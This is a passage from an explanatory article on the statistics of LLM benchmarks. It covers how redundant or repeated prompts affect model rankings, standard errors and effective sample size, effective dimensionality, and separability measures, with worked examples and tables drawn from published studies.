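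In another experiment, the team built up each benchmark one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt least like those already chosen. On *ANLI*, every model scored about 50% on the first 400 prompts, so this diverse selection didn't separate strong models from weak ones. Adding prompts in random order gave scores close to those on the full benchmark.

The 100,000 random sets of weights reversed the top two models on *ANLI* about half the time but almost never changed the order on the news summaries. They also changed scores by as much as 10% on the three question-answering benchmarks and 3% on the summaries.

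The 10% spread is about what chance would produce even if no prompts were redundant. If a model solves 70% of 1,200 unrelated prompts, random weights of this kind change its score with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws will be roughly 11 points apart. Summary scores vary less from prompt to prompt than right-or-wrong answers do, which would explain their narrower spread. These figures can help check whether a lead is large enough to survive small changes to a benchmark, but they don't measure the effect of repeated prompts.

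To find out why some prompts produce similar results, Ailem and colleagues tested, for each prompt, whether other prompts with similar text also had similar results. They found a significant relationship only for the news summaries, where stories about the economy or global warming tended to have similar results. Similar text did not explain the results on *ANLI*, but that dataset also includes notes by the prompt writers on why a model got each prompt wrong, and similar notes were associated with similar results.

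One of these notes concerns a tennis match that ended 6–2, 6–4, where the model may have failed to add the loser's games across the two sets. Another concerns an ice hockey team with 13 wins and 55 losses, and suggests that the model "might not know math". A search for similar wording would separate these prompts by sport, but both depend on arithmetic. Ailem and colleagues conclude that shared points of failure are the more likely source of the correlations, which fits the evidence on behavioural redundancy. An evaluator who balances a benchmark by topic may therefore still give one hidden skill too much weight.

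### How often real rankings change

In later work, changing the mix of prompts usually leaves most of a ranking unchanged. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) ranked models on *MMLU* with three sets of weights. The first counted each subject equally, the second counted each question equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects, as if each appeared twice. The order was the same with all three. Llama 3 70B led the second-placed model by 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 points respectively, far too much for a moderate change in weights to reverse.

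Models in the middle of a ranking are more likely to change places when prompts are removed. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem, draws its prompts from several sources. Leaving out the prompts from PMR-Reddit dropped GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last. Leaving out a source of synthetic prompts moved no model by more than one place. Sometimes the top position changes too, as when *BenchScope* (2026) removed one of two nearly interchangeable benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

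On *SWE-bench Verified*, Huang found that giving each software project equal weight changed some scores by up to 12 points. An agent running on Claude 4.5 Opus tied for first with 79.2% under the ordinary scoring, but scored 76.8% with equal weights. TRAE, an agent running on Doubao-Seed-Code, went from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. Because there were only twelve projects, each equal-weight score had an uncertainty of at least ±6 points, so it is unclear which agent is better under equal weights.

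*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reversals are concentrated among close pairs. Zheng and Yang looked for prompts on which some families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, do better or worse than their general abilities predict. They then ranked the models again using only the half of each benchmark with the smallest family effects, weighting those prompts to keep the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, but the share was much higher among pairs that had been within one point of each other. For comparison, they also drew random halves with the same mix.

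| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, small family effects | Close pairs reversed, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| *MMLU-Pro* | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| *BIG-Bench Hard* | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| *MMLU* | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| *HellaSwag* | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| *WinoGrande* | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Using fewer prompts explains part of the reversal rate, and all of it on *WinoGrande*. On the other four benchmarks, the choice of prompts mattered well beyond chance, even with subject and difficulty held constant. Zheng and Yang chose prompts for their family effects and did not add or remove copies, so their result shows how sensitive close rankings are to the choice of prompts in general. When two models are less than a point apart, their order is weak evidence of which is better unless it holds across different choices of prompts.

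### Is the changed ranking distorted?

That repetition can change a ranking is a matter of arithmetic. The claim that it makes the ranking worse needs a longer argument:

1. A model's score is an average in which the weight of each skill is its share of the prompts.
2. Repeating prompts raises the share of the skill they test.
3. Some pairs of models have different strengths and close scores, so a change in the shares can reverse their order.
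4. The new shares are further from the target distribution.

If all four premises hold, repetition can put two models in the wrong order for the ranking's purpose. Premises 1 and 2 follow from how averages work. An evaluator can check premise 3 from the models' scores on each skill. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, because extra prompts could also bring a benchmark closer to its target. If the target were the bookkeeper's daily work, adding four arithmetic prompts would have corrected the ranking of X and Y.

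*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) argues that an evaluation should adapt automatically to redundant data, so that including every available task does no harm. This goal is attractive to someone who collects tasks from many sources and doesn't know how often each kind should appear. But it assumes that the number of similar tasks carries no information about their importance. There are two objections to this assumption.

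### The objection from demand

People may repeat a request because they need it often. If half of an arena's visitors want help with arithmetic, giving arithmetic half the weight in the ranking helps predict which model will serve the next visitor best. Removing the repeated prompts would make that prediction less accurate.

How well this applies to real arenas depends on who repeats the prompts and why. When Arena left out prompts that the same user had already sent that day, the share of unique prompts rose from 65% to 80%. Arena considers users who repeat prompts helpful, because they judge several pairs of models on the same request and so vote more consistently. But a user who sends a prompt ten times has ten times as much influence on the ranking as one who sends it once, even though both have the same need.

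Test questions are also poor evidence of what users need, since few people need to know how many r's are in "strawberry". Greetings are harder to judge, because people also open real conversations with "hello". Li and colleagues thought first-time visitors sent so many greetings that they might skew the ranking. Removing them is reasonable if the ranking is meant to show which model gives the most useful help, but there is a case for keeping them if it is meant to reflect typical chatbot conversations.

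The objection has less force for fixed benchmarks. When a designer fills a template with 50 sets of numbers, or translates one programming task into 18 languages, the number of variants mostly reflects how easy they are to make, so the proportions are unlikely to match anyone's needs. A designer who samples prompts from real usage records has a better reason for keeping the repeats, provided that the people in the records resemble the people who will use the ranking.

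### The objection from voting

Another defence of repetition comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If each prompt is a voter and the models are the candidates, two prompts with identical results are like two citizens who cast identical ballots, and an election counts both. Liu and colleagues want ratings that ignore copied prompts, and they acknowledge that this aim is "in direct opposition to the spirit of social choice theory".

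In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treat each task as a voter that ranks AI systems by their performance, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. They want the result to stay the same when someone adds near-copies of a system, but they don't want the method to ignore copies of a task. They argue that the evaluator should control how much each task counts, and ignoring copies would prevent the evaluator from doubling a task's weight simply by including it twice.

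Repeated votes can be rare. When Lanctot and colleagues applied their method to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, no two games ranked the programs in the same order. But eight programs can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so two games can test much the same skill and still rank the programs differently.

The comparison with an election works best for an arena, where a person casts every vote. If a hundred visitors send the same request, counting it once would ignore 99 of them. By the same principle, one visitor who votes a hundred times should not count as a hundred people. LMSYS checked the effect of frequent voters by averaging each person's votes first and then averaging over people. Llama 3's win rate went from 54.1% to 54.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%, so the effect was small in that case.

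The comparison with voting is much weaker for a fixed benchmark. Citizens have a claim to equal votes because the result affects each of them, but a template variant has no interests, and counting it gives more influence only to whoever wrote the template. The part of the social-choice argument that still applies is Lanctot and colleagues' point that evaluators need some way to make important tasks count more.

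### Weights from a declared target

Stating the weights gives evaluators that control without copying prompts. Suppose the makers of the X and Y benchmark state that each skill counts for a third of the score. They can keep all six arithmetic prompts at a weight of 1/18 each and give each of the eight coding and writing prompts a weight of 1/12. X then scores 63.3% and Y 66.7%, as they did on the original twelve prompts. Adding a hundred more arithmetic prompts with the same success rates would leave these expected scores unchanged. If the makers later decide to serve bookkeepers, they can raise the weight of arithmetic to a half without writing new prompts.

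When rankings have stated targets, both sides can be right about different rankings. If a site is meant to show what its visitors prefer, common requests from different people should count as often as they occur, and deleting them biases the ranking. If a benchmark is meant to measure general ability across several skills, the designer's extra arithmetic variants give arithmetic too much weight. When the makers state no target, the plain average is still correct for the prompts they used, as Huang points out, but readers have no basis for concluding from it which model is better in general. Both sides will rank a model first if it leads on every skill.

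The model a user should choose can depend on which use the test questions are meant to represent. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assembled a set of questions for an imaginary legal chatbot that needs legal knowledge, reasoning and the ability to write free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first and Qwen3-30B second on a general set balanced by subject, but they swapped places on the legal set. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks keep publishing the plain average but add scores weighted for a few typical uses, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the mix of questions.

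Weights cannot make up for missing results. Huang wanted to give equal weight to four groups of tasks in *AgentRewardBench*, which covers agents that use the web. One of the four models had never run on the group that relies on images, so no reweighting could produce a complete comparison. Weights also cannot add skills that a category's prompts don't test. If all six arithmetic prompts test addition, the arithmetic score leaves out division and percentages even when arithmetic gets a third of the weight. Setting a target weight for each subject or skill corrects for repetition between categories but not within them. Zheng and Yang found ranking reversals even with subject and difficulty held constant, which shows that the remaining differences between prompts matter when two models have similar scores.

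For evaluators with no particular use in mind, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) suggests a target that gives equal weight to every level of difficulty. The paper measures the mismatch between a benchmark and its target by how much weight would have to move along the difficulty scale, and how far, to make the two match. It proves that this mismatch limits how much the gap between two models on the benchmark can differ from their gap under the target, so a model with a large enough lead on a well-matched benchmark also leads under the target. But the guarantee applies only to a target defined by difficulty alone. Replacing one coding prompt among the original twelve with an equally difficult arithmetic prompt doesn't change the mismatch, yet it raises the weight of arithmetic to 5/12 and puts X ahead of Y by 66.7% to 65.8%.

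## How many independent measurements a set of prompts contains

Repeated prompts can make a ranking look more certain than it is, even when they leave its order unchanged. A score's standard error is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar prompts. It is usually calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of prompts the model solves and n is the number of prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 50 unrelated prompts and someone copies them until there are ten of each. Every model's score stays the same, but for a model that solves 70% of the prompts, the calculated error falls from 6.5 points to 2.0. It should still be 6.5, because the copies give no new information about how the model would do on other prompts.

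A score's precision is separate from the number of abilities it reflects. A thousand unrelated arithmetic problems would measure arithmetic precisely but give no information about writing. One prompt for each of a dozen skills would cover more abilities, but luck would strongly affect the result. Effective sample size measures precision, and effective dimensionality is meant to measure breadth.

### The design effect

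Exact copies are an extreme case. A model's results on prompts that share a template or a reading passage usually agree more often than chance, but not always. Let r be the correlation, measured across many groups, between one model's results on two prompts from the same group. If r is 0.5 and the model solves 70% of all prompts, it has an 85% chance of solving a prompt after solving another from the same group, and a 35% chance after failing one. The correlation used to detect redundant prompts is different because it is measured across many models on the same two prompts.

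The effect of r on the standard error follows from how variances add up. Each result has variance v = p(1 − p). In a group of m prompts there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different prompts, and each pair adds r × v to the variance of the group's total:

variance of a group's total = m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the groups are independent of one another, their variances simply add. Dividing by n² to get from the total to the average gives

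variance of the score = (v / n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The factor on the right is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Multiplying the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect gives the correct standard error.

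For 500 prompts in groups of 10 with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is 500 / 5.5, or about 91, and the standard error at 70% accuracy rises from 2.0 points to 4.8. The 95% confidence interval widens from 66%–74% to 61%–79%.

Writing more prompts for the same groups hardly increases the effective sample size. With 50 groups and r = 0.5, it cannot exceed 50 / 0.5 = 100, however many variants each group has. Ten variants per group already reach 91% of that limit. Adding 50 new groups of ten would double the effective sample size.

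Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If r is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25, so 1,000 prompts in groups of 25 give about as much information as 294 independent prompts.

When groups differ in size, evaluators often use the average size for m. This works if the sizes are similar, but it can greatly underestimate the design effect if one group is much larger than the rest. For example, with one group of 91 identical prompts and nine single prompts, using the average size gives a design effect of 10, but the true value is 83.

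### Errors calculated from the groups

In practice an evaluator can skip the estimate of r and calculate the error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the model's average score from each result, adds up these differences within each group, and squares each group's total. The formula is

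clustered error = (1 / n) × √(sum over groups of (group total)²).

Suppose a model takes eight prompts in four pairs, solves both prompts in three pairs and fails both in the fourth. Its average is 0.75, so each success differs from the average by +0.25 and each failure by −0.75. These differences add up to 0.5 in each of the first three pairs and −1.5 in the fourth. The squares of the four totals add up to 3, so the standard error is √3 / 8, or 22 points. Treating each result as its own group gives 15 points. The first error is √2 times the second, as it should be when four of the eight prompts are redundant. If results within pairs were unrelated, the positive and negative differences would tend to cancel, and the two errors would be about equal. The method needs many groups to be reliable, so four would be far too few in a real evaluation.

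Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. *DROP* and *RACE-H* ask several questions about each reading passage, and *MGSM* contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual error | Clustered error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DROP* | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
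| *MGSM* | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| *RACE-H* | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

*RACE-H* has about a third as many questions as *DROP* but nearly three times the effective sample size. It has about three questions per passage, compared with sixteen for *DROP*, and the design effect implies a correlation within passages of about 0.1, compared with about 0.5. For *MGSM* the implied correlation is about 0.3, so a translated problem is far from an exact copy. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow.

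Repeated answers to one prompt need the same treatment. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gives each model 225 short scenarios, 30 times each. At temperature 0, the setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers, the repeated answers are almost identical. Counting all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

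The correction can also be small. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), judges compared research proposals from four models in 1,200 pairs, six for each of 200 sets of background literature. To estimate the uncertainty in the ratings, the researchers resampled the data 10,000 times, first pair by pair and then in whole sets of six. Keeping the sets together widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, and the models ranked in the same order every time.

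In an arena, grouping votes by prompt barely increases the estimated variance. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) grouped the votes for every pair of models in its Arena data, and the 99th percentile of the increase was below 0.1%. A given pair of models is rarely compared twice on the same prompt, and this method, like Arena's duplicate filter, treats reworded repeats as separate prompts.

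### A gap between models has its own effective sample size

The effective sample size of a dataset depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Similarly, a set of prompts can have quite different effective sample sizes for a model's score and for its lead over another model, and a ranking depends on the lead.

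Miller recommends working with the difference between two models' results on each prompt. If some reading passages are hard for both models, the differences on those passages stay near zero. The shared difficulty makes each model's score less certain, but it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Grouping affects the comparison only if one model tends to beat the other on whole groups, for instance because it is better at every problem in Swahili. The clustered formula still applies, with the differences in place of the results.

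Grouping also affects how many prompts a comparison needs. In an example with plausible values, Miller finds that detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time takes 969 independent prompts. If the differences had a design effect of 5.5, the same test would take about 5,300 prompts.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, includes 5,180 questions of one type generated from only 118 expert rules, or about 44 per rule. Treating every question as independent gave a p-value of 0.15 for the gap between the top two models, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least that large 15% of the time. Comparing the models rule by rule raised the p-value to 0.51. None of the four leading models was clearly better than another.

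De Silva and colleagues also put the effective sample size at about 130, using a correlation within rules of 0.896. That correlation looks too high. It would mean that models got nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong, and that the accuracy of a model averaging 75% would vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points. The paper reports 22 points, which suggests a correlation of about 0.25. Intervals calculated directly from the rules were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. The rule-by-rule comparison of the top models doesn't depend on the correlation.

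### The right groups depend on the claim

Prompts that share a passage or a template clearly form a group. It is less clear whether prompts on the same subject do, and grouping them by subject can completely change where a score's uncertainty seems to come from.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* studied five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, scoring each by the plain average of its *GSM8K* and *MMLU* accuracies. *GSM8K* supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the score's sampling variance. The reason is that a benchmark's variance shrinks as its number of questions grows. If v is the variance of a single result and is similar on both benchmarks, then

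variance of the score = ¼ × (v / 1,319 + v / 14,042),

and the *GSM8K* term is 91% of the total. Doubling the number of *GSM8K* questions would therefore cut the variance by about 45%, while doubling the much larger *MMLU* would cut it by less than 5%.

This calculation assumes that another version of *MMLU* would have new questions on the same 57 subjects. The researchers then also drew whole subjects at random, with all their questions, and *MMLU*'s share of the variance rose from 9% to 86.7%. Since the *GSM8K* term didn't change, *MMLU*'s own variance must have grown roughly 65-fold, so its 14,042 questions give about as much precision as a little over 200 independent ones. The smaller variance is appropriate for a claim about these 57 subjects, and the larger one for a claim about academic knowledge in general, of which the subjects are only a sample.

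Most of this extra uncertainty cancels when two models answer the same questions, because hard subjects tend to be hard for both. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, letting the *MMLU* subjects vary raised the standard error of the top model's lead over its comparator only from 0.40 to 0.41 points. The same change moved the third-placed model's lead from just above the usual significance threshold to just below it. Of 394 gaps between adjacently ranked models from different developers, only three passed the threshold even when all questions were treated as independent.

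### Counting directions of difference

Precision can be high even if every prompt tests the same skill. To measure breadth, an evaluator has to look at how results vary across models. If the models that do well on one score also do well on all the others, the scores are effectively the same measurement, at least for those models.

The calculation starts from the correlation between each pair of scores over all the models. It is always possible to replace correlated scores with the same number of combinations that are uncorrelated with one another. The variances of these combinations are the eigenvalues of the correlation table. A large eigenvalue means that models differ a lot along that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means that they don't differ along it at all. *BenchScope* defines effective dimensionality as the participation ratio, a formula from physics:

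effective dimensionality = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

If two of three scores are identical and the third is unrelated to them, the identical pair forms one direction with variance 2, the third score forms another with variance 1, and the remaining direction has no variance. The eigenvalues are therefore 2, 1 and 0, and the result is 3² / (4 + 1) = 1.8. It would be 3 if all three scores were unrelated and 1 if all three were identical.

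The answer is 1.8 rather than 2 because the formula also depends on how evenly the variation is spread. With ten identical scores and one unrelated score, it gives 11² / (100 + 1) = 1.2. There are still two distinct directions, and the unrelated score is as informative as before, but it is now only a small part of the total variation.

If every pair of k scores has the same correlation r, the formula becomes k / (1 + (k − 1)r²). This resembles the formula for effective sample size, but r is squared and is a correlation across models. Ten scores with correlations of 0.5 have an effective dimensionality of 3.1, while fourteen scores with correlations of 0.95 have an effective dimensionality of 1.1.

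### Breadth in 22 benchmarks

*BenchScope* applied the formula to 22 benchmarks in eight fields, with more than 8,400 model evaluations. Where it had results for single prompts, it first subtracted each prompt's average pass rate, so that differences in difficulty would not count as breadth. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rows × models | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
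| *BigCodeBench* (complete) | Practical programming | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 |
| *SWE-bench Verified* | Repairs to real software | 500 × 134 | 7.9 |
| *MMLU-Pro* | Academic knowledge | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 |
| *LiveBench* | Mixed tasks | 494 × 195 | 5.9 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | Six benchmark scores | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 |
| *BFCL* | Use of software functions | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 |
| *MATH* | Competition mathematics | 7 × 188 | 1.3 |
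| *GAIA* | General assistant tasks | 3 × 3,098 | 1.2 |

The rows are single prompts in the large tables and average scores in the small ones. Effective dimensionality can't exceed the number of rows, so it could be at most 3 for *GAIA*, which has one row for each of three difficulty levels.

The Open LLM Leaderboard reports six scores that behave like fewer than two independent scores. Its most redundant pair is *BIG-Bench Hard* (*BBH*) and *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of *MMLU*. Their rank correlation is 0.96 across all models and between 0.88 and 0.97 within seven smaller groups. Leaving out *MMLU-Pro* changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Leaving out *IFEval*, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly, changes it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

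Averaging all six scores gives a third of the weight to the signal shared by *BBH* and *MMLU-Pro*. Removing *MMLU-Pro* lowers that weight to a fifth, because *BBH* is then the only score with that signal. After the removal, the leading model fell to fourth and a version of Qwen2.5-72B took first place. The overall ranking changed little, with about 97% of model pairs keeping their order and nine of the top ten models staying in the top ten. But small changes in score can move a model many places in a list of 4,576, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

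*BenchScope* also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six scores. The leader under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader lost first place in 12% of draws when the weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. It ranked 441st on *MATH*. These figures are poor evidence of redundancy, though, because new weights can change the leader only if the scores rank models differently.

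### Why topic labels are a poor guide

*BFCL*, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, divides its prompts into 20 categories. *BenchScope* grouped categories with similar results across 109 models and found seven groups. One group contained simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, with correlations of up to 0.84, and another contained six categories that involve choosing or combining several functions. The effective dimensionality of 1.5 is lower than the number of groups because one direction accounts for 81% of the variation between models, and the other groups, though distinct, contribute little.

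*MMLU-Pro* covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics. The average correlation between subject scores is 0.95, and the correlation between mathematics and physics is 0.99. The effective dimensionality of the subject scores is 1.1. Balancing the exam by subject would therefore barely change how it ranks most models.

*BigCodeBench* shows the reverse, with a single label but the highest figure. In one experiment, 100 tasks that use the same programming library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. The 100 tasks with the most similar results had an effective dimensionality of about 10. The variety came from something other than the libraries, possibly the logic of each task.

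These examples are more convincing than the overall correlation between the number of categories and effective dimensionality. Across 12 benchmarks, that correlation was −0.04, but it rose to +0.96 when *BenchScope* left out *BigCodeBench*. It is therefore unclear whether benchmarks with more categories usually have higher effective dimensionality. A designer still needs to check whether a particular benchmark's categories rank models differently.

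### What the figure leaves uncertain

A high effective dimensionality can come from many skills or from a lot of noise. If every model guessed at random, no two prompts would agree more than expected by chance, and the differences between models would be spread across many small directions. For T prompts and N models, effective dimensionality would then be about T × N / (T + N), or 135 for a table the size of *BigCodeBench*'s.

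Right-or-wrong results contain much of this noise. *BenchScope* tested the formula on artificial results generated from a known number of abilities. The formula put the benchmarks in almost the right order, but its estimates of that number were 1.5 to 8 times too high. Correcting for right-or-wrong scoring roughly halves the estimates for real benchmarks.

For *BigCodeBench*, only about eight directions were stronger than those in shuffled data. When the researchers split the models into random halves and repeated the analysis, the strongest direction was stable, the second was moderately stable, and the rest depended on which models were in each half. The raw figure of 28.9 is therefore not evidence of 29 programming skills.

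The result also depends on how many models are included and which ones. For *BigCodeBench*, it falls from 29 to 7 when the analysis uses only 10 of the 153 models. For *MMLU-Pro*, it is 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 in a similar table with 118. It is therefore safest to compare benchmarks using tables of the same size. With 300 prompts and 50 models each, the result was still much higher for *BigCodeBench* (19.7) than for *SWE-bench Verified* (7.5) or *BFCL* (1.5).

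The sign of a correlation can depend on which models are included. Among 188 well-known models, those with higher scores on *MATH* tended to score lower on *MuSR*, a test of reasoning about stories, with a correlation of −0.64. Over all 4,576 models the correlation was +0.50, largely because that group has a different mix of model sizes and bigger models tend to do better on both tests. The six leaderboard scores also overlap less among the best models than among the fairly good ones. In groups of 500 models with similar overall scores, effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top, so two scores that are redundant across all the models may still help to separate the best ones.

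Prompts that are redundant for today's models may separate later ones, as with the programming task set in three languages. A model trained mostly on legal documents could do much better on law than on biology, and an evaluator who had deleted the law questions would miss the difference.

Low effective dimensionality is acceptable in a test of one skill. A good arithmetic test should give similar results on all its prompts, and *MATH*'s value of 1.3 suggests that its parts mostly measure the same thing. If an arithmetic test had a value of 15, its designer should suspect noise or unintended demands, such as difficult vocabulary. A low value is a problem only when people treat the benchmark as a measure of many abilities, or count several benchmarks of the same ability as separate evidence in a ranking.

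### Ranking models by what the benchmarks share

If one direction dominates, an evaluator could try to isolate it and rank the models by that alone. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this for more than 4,000 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six accounts of how the prompts are related and chose one in which each result depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark:

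chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × g + c × s − b))).

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its extra strength on that benchmark, b reflects the prompt's difficulty, and a and c measure how strongly the result depends on g and s, respectively. Some pairs of prompts remained correlated under all six accounts, which is evidence of local dependence that the benchmark labels do not explain.

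The ranking by general ability (g) was broadly similar to the published one, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and about 83% of model pairs in the same order. The top 1% changed much more, and only one of its roughly 40 models was still there when ranked by g. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, as did 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise in how models are built, submitted and tested. It is hard to tell how much of the change in rank comes from separating out the general factor, g, because their estimate of g also depends on a model's size, type of tuning and submitter. Such estimates usually pull a model's score towards what is typical for its size and origin, so an unusually good small model could lose places for that reason alone.

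A change in rank is also not necessarily a correction. The factor specific to *IFEval* hardly depended on model size, but it was much higher for models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a user asks. This fits *BenchScope*'s finding that *IFEval* overlaps least with the other five benchmarks. Ranking by g leaves out this factor, which is reasonable for a study of general ability but would mislead someone choosing an assistant to follow detailed instructions.

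## Three measures called separability

Even a benchmark with many independent prompts may fail to tell two models apart if the models are close in ability or the prompts are too easy. Researchers use the name separability for three different measures of how well a benchmark or a prompt tells models apart. Separability with confidence is the share of model pairs whose scores on a whole benchmark differ by more than their margins of error. Prompt separability is the average difference between models' results on one prompt. Generation separability compares the text of two models' answers to one prompt, regardless of which answer is better. A prompt can have a high value on one measure and zero on another.

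### Counting the pairs a benchmark separates

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced separability with confidence to assess Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, and a model's score is its win rate against that fixed opponent. The measure relies on the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling:

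1. Draw as many results as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some results appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every model's score from the drawn results.
3. Repeat this many times (100 in the original study) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of each model's scores as its confidence interval.
4. Count the pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap, and divide by the number of pairs.

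The original comparison used 20 leading models from April 2024, which form 190 pairs. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are older benchmarks that also use a language model as the judge.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Pairs separated | Separability with confidence | Rank correlation with human votes | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 166 | 87.4% | 93.2% | 90.9% |
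| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 800 | 158 | 83.2% | 91.9% | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 43 | 22.6% | 89.9% | 26.6% |

MT-Bench ranks the models almost as humans do, but it leaves 147 of the 190 pairs unresolved. The rank correlation doesn't show this because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

Separability has the opposite weakness, since it ignores whether the order is right. A benchmark that scored answers by their length would separate most pairs of models with great confidence. Li and colleagues therefore also used a measure called agreement with confidence. A pair of models scores +1 if the benchmark and the human votes separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate it. The paper describes the result as an average over all pairs, but the published figures must leave some pairs out, because MT-Bench's 26.6% is higher than the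 22.6% of pairs it separates. The omitted pairs are probably those that the human votes do not separate.

An experiment with different judges shows why both numbers are needed. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 83.7% of pairs, slightly more than the 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But agreement with the human votes was only 66.7% with Claude, compared with 84.8% with Gemini.

### How models, prompts and copies change the figure

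Separability with confidence depends heavily on which models an evaluator includes. Suppose five models are so close that a benchmark separates none of their ten pairs. If the evaluator adds five much weaker models, which are also close to one another, the benchmark will separate all 25 pairs that combine a strong model with a weak one. Its separability rises from 0% to 56% (25 of 45 pairs), although the prompts are the same and the benchmark still can't separate the strong models from one another.

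The choice of models may also have affected the original study. On ten of the 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 88.9% of pairs, while two random samples of arena prompts separated 68.9% and 64.4%. On all 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 80.5%, while two random samples of 500 prompts separated 74.7% and 76.3%. Its lead was 20 to 25 percentage points on the ten models but only 4 to 6 on all 20. The two comparisons used different random prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

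Even 500 randomly chosen prompts separated about three quarters of the model pairs, so most of Arena-Hard-Auto's lead over MT-Bench in separability must come from the number of prompts and the way of scoring. Careful selection made a bigger difference to agreement with human votes, which was 84.2% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 57.5% and 66.1% for the two random samples.

Adding prompts raises separability because confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, separates 38% of model pairs with one of its datasets, over 71% with another and 79% with all of them pooled. The paper presents this as support for using diverse datasets. But pooling also makes the sample larger, which would narrow the intervals even if every dataset tested the same skill. Comparisons are fairer between sets of equal size, as in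 *EffiEval* (2025), which uses separability to compare ways of choosing 100 prompts from a larger benchmark.

Copies can raise it too. Suppose models X and Y take a benchmark of 1,800 different prompts, 600 for each skill, and score exactly 63.3% and 66.7%. The 95% intervals are 61.1% to 65.6% for X and 64.5% to 68.8% for Y. They overlap, so the pair does not count as separated. Now someone copies every prompt once. The scores stay the same, but the bootstrap treats the benchmark as 3,600 independent prompts, and the intervals shrink by

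1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29%.

The intervals are now 61.8% to 64.9% and 65.1% to 68.2%, so the pair counts as separated without any new information about either model. Near-duplicates have a weaker effect. If each prompt had a variant whose results had a correlation of 0.5 with the original's, the calculated intervals would be 18% too narrow.

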